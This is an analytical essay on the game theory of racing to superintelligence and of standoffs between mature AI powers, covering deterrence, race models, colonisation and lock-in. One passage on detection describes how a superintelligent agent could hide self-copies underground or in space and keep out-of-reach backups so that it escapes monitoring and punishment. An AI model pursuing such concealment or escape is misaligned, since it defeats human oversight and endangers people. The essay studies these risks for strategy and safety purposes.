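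Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, so clear warnings and inspections should make mistakes less likely. This is reasonable for inspections, but *Superintelligence Strategy* also advises states to expand their ability to carry out cyberattacks, which would make it easier to act on a false alarm.

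Another objection is that a state loses no more from sabotage than from giving up voluntarily, since either way it loses its project. If a project costs 1, success is worth 100 and the chance of escaping sabotage is 5%, the state can expect to gain 4 by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that each step of sabotage would signal that worse could follow. Their answer relies on the threat of further punishment, so denial alone may not be enough.

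David Abecassis has argued that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, saying that under most projections it would take months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier limits.

Even if MAIM works, it does not lead directly to a mature standoff. It keeps the peace by leaving every state's AI projects exposed to sabotage, whereas mature powers are supposed to be safe because their industry is dispersed and well defended. At some point, states would have to give up the first kind of safety for the second. A state that dispersed its data centres to protect itself would look much like one preparing a bid for dominance.

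### The "suicide region"

Fear of a shared disaster might seem enough to stop a race. Tan argues that it may not be. In a model from December 2025, two equally capable players compete to deploy an advanced AI worth V. With probability π, the AI is safe. The player that deploys it then gets most of V, and the other gets a share S. If the AI is not safe, both players lose D. Deployment also costs the leader I. The payoffs are

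Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player decides whether it would rather lead or follow. The player prefers to lead once V exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)π)

But deployment is worth more than nothing to the leader only if V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where both players rush to deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. A greater disaster makes the region larger, because increasing D raises the second threshold but doesn't change the first.

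Tan's main case assumes that the winner takes everything, so S is zero. The table shows how the thresholds change if the loser gets a share. It uses a cost of 1, a disaster of 100 and an even chance that the AI is safe.

| Loser's share | Players race if V exceeds | Deployment pays if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 102 |
| 25% | 4 | 136 |
| 40% | 10 | 170 |
| 49% | 100 | 200 |
| 50% | no value is enough | 204 |

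Giving the loser a modest share hardly helps in this example, because deployment costs so little that even a small advantage from leading is enough to start a race. The suicide region closes only when the split is almost equal. Tan suggests treaties that share the benefits of AI, and large deposits that developers would forfeit for deploying a system without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to close the region, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that much.

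The result depends at least as much on the assumption that somebody will deploy in any case. A player that waits in Tan's model faces exactly the same risk of disaster from its rival. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability r. If the winner takes everything, a player prefers to deploy once V exceeds

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π

With the same numbers, the threshold is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 12 if the chance is 90% and 52 if it is 50%. A small chance that the rival will hold back therefore restores much of the deterrent effect of disaster. This also weakens Tan's claim that a smaller accident, a "warning shot", would not slow the race, because such an accident might convince each side that the other had become more cautious.

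Overconfidence, by contrast, encourages players to deploy first. If a player thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 49% chance, it would rather deploy first, however little the AI is worth, because it expects this to make disaster slightly less likely. This may be the most realistic part of the model, since developers often think they are more careful than their competitors.

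Other models allow players to hold back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let two states choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a safe victory is worth 1 and catastrophe costs C, racing is worth at most 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative if C is above about 5.7. Roussel and colleagues find that both states may pause out of self-interest if they fear catastrophe enough, and that a smaller advantage for the winner makes this easier. In some cases, both would prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other to pause.

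They also find that the pressure to race is strongest when the two states are almost level. If rivals approach maturity nearly together, the short lag makes it harder for one side to conquer the other, but it also gives both sides more reason to cut corners on safety.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race forever if the risk is low, but perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium if the risk is high enough. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4% a year if they raced and by 2% if they kept pace with safety research. Keeping pace would be better for both if racing carried a steady risk of disaster above 2% a year.

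The firms in this model can see each other's progress and still earn profits if they fall behind, so a firm that pauses does not lose everything. Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their latest models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development, and that the heads of several rival companies soon expressed support.

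Tan agrees that monitoring would steady the early part of a race but thinks it could make the end more dangerous. A state that saw its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system at once, since it would have nothing to gain by waiting. Monitoring would therefore work best alongside an agreement to share the benefits.

### Whether detection could restrain a leader

A leader might also hold back because it expects others to catch it preparing an attack. An attacker that needs secrecy has to avoid mistakes at every stage, which the security specialist Richard Bejtlich called the "intruder's dilemma" in 2009. This qualifies the common saying in security that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the overall chance of exposure is 88%.

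Suppose an undetected attack would gain G, while an attacker that is caught gains nothing and pays a penalty P. If d is the chance of detection, the attack is worthwhile only if

(1 − d)G > dP

With G at 100 and P at 50, detection deters the attack if d is above two-thirds. Larger plots are usually easier to detect because they need more equipment and involve more people who might reveal them. Several powers could therefore keep the peace without a ruler above them if they could watch one another closely and agreed to punish any attacker.

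This argument assumes that the victims survive, can find the attacker and know roughly what to look for. These conditions might not hold if the attacker is superintelligent. It could move factories and copies of itself underground or into space, where its rivals were not watching, and let them multiply. It could then attack with a weapon that nobody else had thought of. Hiding in this way would lower d in the formula. An agent that cared about little besides its own survival would also have less to fear from punishment once it had backups out of reach, which would lower P.

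The objection is strongest before maturity, when new weapons are still possible and most of the Solar System is unwatched. Mature rivals would have no unknown weapons to fear, and sensors on every comet would leave far fewer places to hide. But installing those sensors could take decades because so many comets are far from the Sun. If an intelligence explosion took only months, the leader would have its best chance to act long before the sensors were in place.

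## What a lasting standoff would mean for humans and for the long-term future

If several superintelligent agents reach technological maturity and none can gain by attacking another, the resulting peace would cover only those who can defend themselves and anyone they choose to protect. Humans without powerful AI on their side would depend entirely on one of these agents for protection. Its defences would keep rivals out but would not restrain how it treated the humans living within its borders.

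### Why the peace may not cover humans

When an attacker faces people with no mature weapons, p in the attack condition is close to one, and K and q are close to zero. Taking what those people have is then worthwhile even if V is tiny, unless the attacker prefers to leave them alone.

A power that left humans alone would give up very little. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a power with a million stars could let humans keep that sunlight and lose about one part in two million billion of its output. A ruler that cared even slightly about people could therefore let them live well. But an agent that didn't care about them would have no reason to give up even that much, as Yudkowsky has pointed out about AI systems whose goals differ from ours.

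A distant power that cared about humans could not easily rescue them, because the defences that make a standoff stable would also stop a rescue. It could offer to pay for their safety instead. If the ruling power valued the Earth's resources at 1 and the distant power valued the humans' safety at 1,000, any price in between would benefit both. However, every other power would learn from the payment that humans make valuable hostages, and a cynical ruler might raise more humans to sell.

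Humans would be safer if AI systems loyal to them held territory and forces of their own. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that human institutions may be badly suited to this. A police force or military alliance might have no mandate to settle space, so its AI would leave nearly all of the Solar System's energy to whoever took it. If a hostile AI captured a millionth of the Sun's output and aimed it at Earth, the planet would receive more than 2,000 times its normal sunlight.

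According to the post, defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon someone could build from the rest. A reader replied that large structures in space are fragile, so defenders on Earth might be able to destroy a giant laser with few resources. That seems right for the early stages, but the defenders would have to notice the laser before it is powerful enough to hit them first.

### Human labour and human values

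In 2025 Carlsmith distinguished between whether human labour can compete and whether human values can. Once technology is mature, he expects biological humans to be less efficient than machines at almost every job. But human values could still direct the machines' work, just as a parent who is bad at fighting can hire a guard to protect their children. AI systems acting for humanity could compete as hard as any other AI and use what they gained for human purposes.

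This would require people to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Any extra effort or loss of performance this involves, often called an alignment tax, would be a handicap. Carlsmith worries more about handicaps that come from the values themselves, which would remain even if there were no alignment tax. A power that refuses to lie or exploit has fewer strategies, and one that has to protect fragile human bodies has a weakness that its rivals lack. A rival might also gain by acting before it has thought carefully, or by not caring whether its successors share its goals.

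A more hopeful view is the strategy-stealing assumption, a term alignment researcher Paul Christiano borrowed from game theory. On this view, agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy that works for others. An agent that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually build. If the assumption is true, a group that starts with 30% of the world's resources and equally good AI should end up with about 30% of the influence over the future.

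### Agents that want only to expand

The assumption may fail against agents that Shulman and Carlsmith call "locusts", which value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which an agent that wanted to use galaxies for something, even just to make paperclips, would not do.

Treaties do not help much against locusts. Two ordinary rivals that burn resources to outrun each other would both benefit from an agreement to slow down. A locust likes the race itself, and may also like building weapons, so others have little to offer it.

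Shulman has argued that locusts would have almost no advantage in settling the universe. A civilisation that wants to create happy lives could expand almost as fast by waiting to create them until it has reached the farthest galaxies. Its probes would only need to carry some extra instructions, which Shulman suggests might slow them by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, they would be about a hundredth of a light year behind. In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of space puts distant galaxies out of reach, so settlement would end while the gap was still small.

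The speed of light also limits how much a locust can gain by burning more fuel. The table shows how far a settler would be behind light after the light had travelled 10 billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space. This distance is the largest lead any rival could have over the settler.

| Launch speed | Energy per kilogram | Distance behind light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.2 × 10^17 joules | 1 billion light years |
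| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10^17 joules | 100 million light years |
| 0.999c | 1.9 × 10^18 joules | 10 million light years |
| 0.9999c | 6.3 × 10^18 joules | 1 million light years |

Even at the highest of these speeds, launching a one-tonne probe takes only as much energy as the Sun emits in 16 microseconds, so a civilisation could match a locust's launch speed without using much energy. Wasting resources might still help a locust in other ways, such as letting it brake from a higher speed, survive more dust or build new probes sooner at each stop.

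Strong defences limit locusts further by keeping them from taking galaxies that others have already settled and prepared to defend. One commenter replying to Carlsmith estimated about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and concluded that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose roughly 20% of the future's value on average.

This estimate treats locusts as taking everything if attack is easier and nothing if defence is easier. But locusts could also reach unclaimed galaxies first. If they got a quarter of all galaxies this way even when defence had the advantage, the expected loss would be 40%. The 80% chance that defence has the advantage is also a personal judgement with no model behind it. The same commenter noted that the most efficient structures may be easy targets, and gave about a 40% chance that vacuum decay, a separate danger, is possible.

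Locusts would also be harder to deter than ordinary rivals. At the illustrative ratio of 30 to one, a defender that spends 4% of its resources makes conquest unprofitable for an ordinary attacker of any size. But a locust that enjoys spending resources on an attack does not count them as a loss, so the defender has to be able to withstand everything the locust can send. This takes about 3% of the defender's resources if the locust is the same size, and a third if the locust is ten times as large.

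Carlsmith concedes that locusts are a convenient example, because he was free to pick whichever values would do best against good ones. Real competition may never produce locusts, but it might still push agents in that direction, since those that start to value power for its own sake could gain a slight edge. A locust civilisation might also have some value. It would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and its members might be conscious, though nobody knows whether they would be happy.

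### The race for unclaimed resources

If a settler can hold a galaxy with few resources once it arrives, arriving slightly before a rival may secure the whole galaxy. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled this kind of competition. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up their resources, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land keeps the oasis, because he finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights in unclaimed oases when travel speeds are so limited.

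In the model, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds, as long as there are empty oases to land on, is

G = N/A

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, so it founds ten new colonies. A neighbour that left earlier with only 100 seeds would still found one, and that one would be ahead. After many generations, the colonists at the frontier are therefore descended from those that put every surplus into speed. G falls to one there, so on average only one seed from each oasis founds a new colony.

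Tougher seeds also do better at the frontier. If one seed in a trillion survives the journey, doubling the seeds' toughness can raise this to one in a million, and doubling it again to one in a thousand.

Hanson's model allows for large regions far behind the frontier with plenty of unused resources, so he does not predict that colonists will burn everything, despite the paper's title. The few colonists remaining there hurry to catch up, and a more patient civilisation could settle these regions later.

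The result depends on many generations of settlement. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with sending probes over very long distances, which takes few generations and so gives evolution less time to favour the most wasteful settlers. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that our descendants' behaviour will also depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

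Two powers racing to claim resources in space could both end up with much more if they coordinated. Suppose each would seize half of the unclaimed resources but burn 40% of its share to get there first. Out of a total of 100, each would end up with 30. If they divided the galaxies in advance and travelled without hurrying, each could have close to 50. They would have to agree before launching any probes, because neither could catch one that was already moving at nearly the speed of light.

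*How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread space settlement to keep options open, but anyone who broke the delay would get a head start over those still deliberating. The paper also describes a similar race within the Solar System. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim the unowned resources there and then outgrow everyone else without attacking them, so their defences would not help.

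### Cruel regimes and permanent choices

Strong defences protect cruel regimes as well as decent ones. On Earth, invasion has sometimes ended an atrocity, as it did when Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979. In a lasting standoff, nobody could invade to end an atrocity, even one that filled a galaxy with suffering.

Dividing the universe among several powers makes it more likely that some cruelty exists, but does not change how much to expect on average. Suppose each ruler has a 10% chance of being cruel. With a single ruler, there is a 10% chance that cruelty covers everything. With ten equal and independent rulers, there is a 65% chance that at least one is cruel. In both cases, an average of 10% of all resources ends up under cruel rule.

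A standoff could also make early choices permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a regime could use AI to keep the same constitution indefinitely. It would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, let the AI direct the police and army, and store copies of the AI in many places. As the enforcing AIs learned and changed, the regime could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

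Other technologies would remove more causes of change. Rulers might never die, and they could design citizens who sincerely agreed with them, which would make surveillance unnecessary. Foreign powers could still overthrow such a regime unless strong defences kept the balance of power in place for ever. A regime that controlled only one star or galaxy could then last as long as a world government.

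MacAskill builds on *AGI and Lock-In*, in which Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain. Society can keep changing after lock-in. For example, a constitution with rules for its own reform might change many times, but its first version would still limit what it could become.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. This variance measures how much better or worse the future could still turn out. He thinks most of the drop will come from events other than human extinction or AI takeover. He bases the estimate of a third on judgement rather than a model.

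The same tools could make good commitments permanent. For example, rival powers could agree that humans would always keep the Earth, then build that rule into all their military and police AIs. This would protect humans better than one ruler's goodwill, as long as each power could check the other's machines. But none of this is certain to work. Carlsmith questions whether anyone could foresee and control enough to keep a society on a chosen path indefinitely. If no one can, cruel regimes may eventually fall from within.

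### What an expensive peace does to the powers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two rival states that do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage and better when that advantage is smaller or larger.

Each state starts with resources worth 1. The winner of a war takes everything and never needs to arm again, while the loser gets nothing. If the attacker has arms A and the defender has arms D, the attacker wins with probability

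mA/(mA + D)

where m measures the attacker's advantage. If m is 0.1, the attacker needs ten times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning.

The table shows a simple case of the model in which both states are extremely patient, the winner gets full use of the loser's resources, and a war permanently destroys a tenth of what the two own together.

| Arms an attacker needs for an even chance | Share of resources each state must spend to keep the peace |
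|---|---|
| 30 times the defender's | 3% |
| 10 times | 10% |
| 5 times | 40% |
| Less than 5 times | No amount is enough |

At five to one, peace leaves each state with only 60% of its resources. War would leave an average of 90%, even counting the loser's share as zero. By this measure, the two states together would be better off if one conquered the other.

Welfare rises further as the attacker's advantage grows, for two reasons. First, when striking first matters more than having extra weapons, states that care partly about the present spend less on arms. Second, wars are shorter. In the most detailed version of the model, each military operation has a 1/(m + 1) chance of ending in stalemate, and each stalemate leads to another operation. The average war therefore takes 11 operations if m is 0.1, two if m is 1, and 1.1 if m is 10.

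The result does not apply if even a certain victory would do the winner more harm than good. Neither state would then attack, however large the attacker's advantage. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have put many countries in this position.

The model measures the two states' total welfare, which improves on the right side of the U even though one state loses everything. The model also leaves out accidental wars and the danger that a bad regime might win. Bressler and colleagues stress that merging voluntarily is better than conquest, since it ends spending on arms without a war.

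One argument is that people benefit from political union in places that are easy to attack from within but hard to attack from outside, such as the island of Great Britain. Star systems may be like this, and perhaps galaxies too. Powers within a galaxy might therefore do best to unite, while staying separate from those in neighboring galaxies.

### Separate powers, a shared authority or a singleton

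The best argument for separate armed powers is that no single ruler's mistakes or cruelty can spread everywhere, and different societies can try different ways of living. This arrangement works well only if defence takes few resources at every distance where rivals meet, locust-like expanders cannot claim most of the universe first, and nobody can build a weapon that destroys everyone. Humans would also need to be strong themselves or have a reliable protector.

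A shared authority with narrow powers could fill some of these gaps. It could forbid conquest, divide unclaimed galaxies, look for weapons that would destroy both sides, and guarantee humans and other weak groups a minimum standard of treatment. Its members would govern themselves in everything else, and they could stop giving up output to stay dispersed. But the authority would have to be strong enough to defeat any member yet unable to expand its own powers. It would also need forces everywhere, since orders from a distant capital could take thousands of years to arrive. An AI that all the members had built and inspected together might meet these conditions, if the methods for checking code and hardware work well enough.

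A singleton could end military spending and the race for resources. It could stop cruelty anywhere within its reach and take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the universe. If rivals formed it by merging their goals, it might serve all of them. But nobody could correct a singleton that started with bad values or later acquired them. A singleton might also meet an alien civilisation and become one of several powers again.

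To illustrate the trade-offs, suppose each ruler independently has a 30% chance of using its resources well, and armed powers give up 30% of their output to stay dispersed.

| Arrangement | Average share of potential output used well | Chance that at least some is used well |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate armed powers | 21% | 97% |
| Ten powers under a shared authority | 30% | 97% |
| Singleton | 30% | 30% |

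The shared authority does best here because the example assumes that it uses no resources and never exceeds its powers. If it had a one-in-five chance of taking over and becoming a singleton, its 97% chance would fall to 84%. If all ten powers had copied the same values, the chance would be only 30% under either arrangement.

The best arrangement depends partly on what people value. Someone who thinks twice as many good lives are twice as good should care most about the average, and might accept a singleton to avoid the losses from dispersal. The last column should matter more to people who mainly want humanity to survive somewhere, and they would prefer several powers.

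Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require substantial limits on competition, at least to stop locusts from arising or growing too strong. He also finds such limits frightening, and compares them to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so they could not overthrow him. An authority that decides which new minds may exist could easily use that power against harmless ones.

Some of these choices are also easier to reverse than others. Separate powers could set up a shared authority after a thousand years of peace, although that authority could not bind settlers who had already travelled out of reach. A singleton could in principle divide itself into independent powers, but nobody could force it to.
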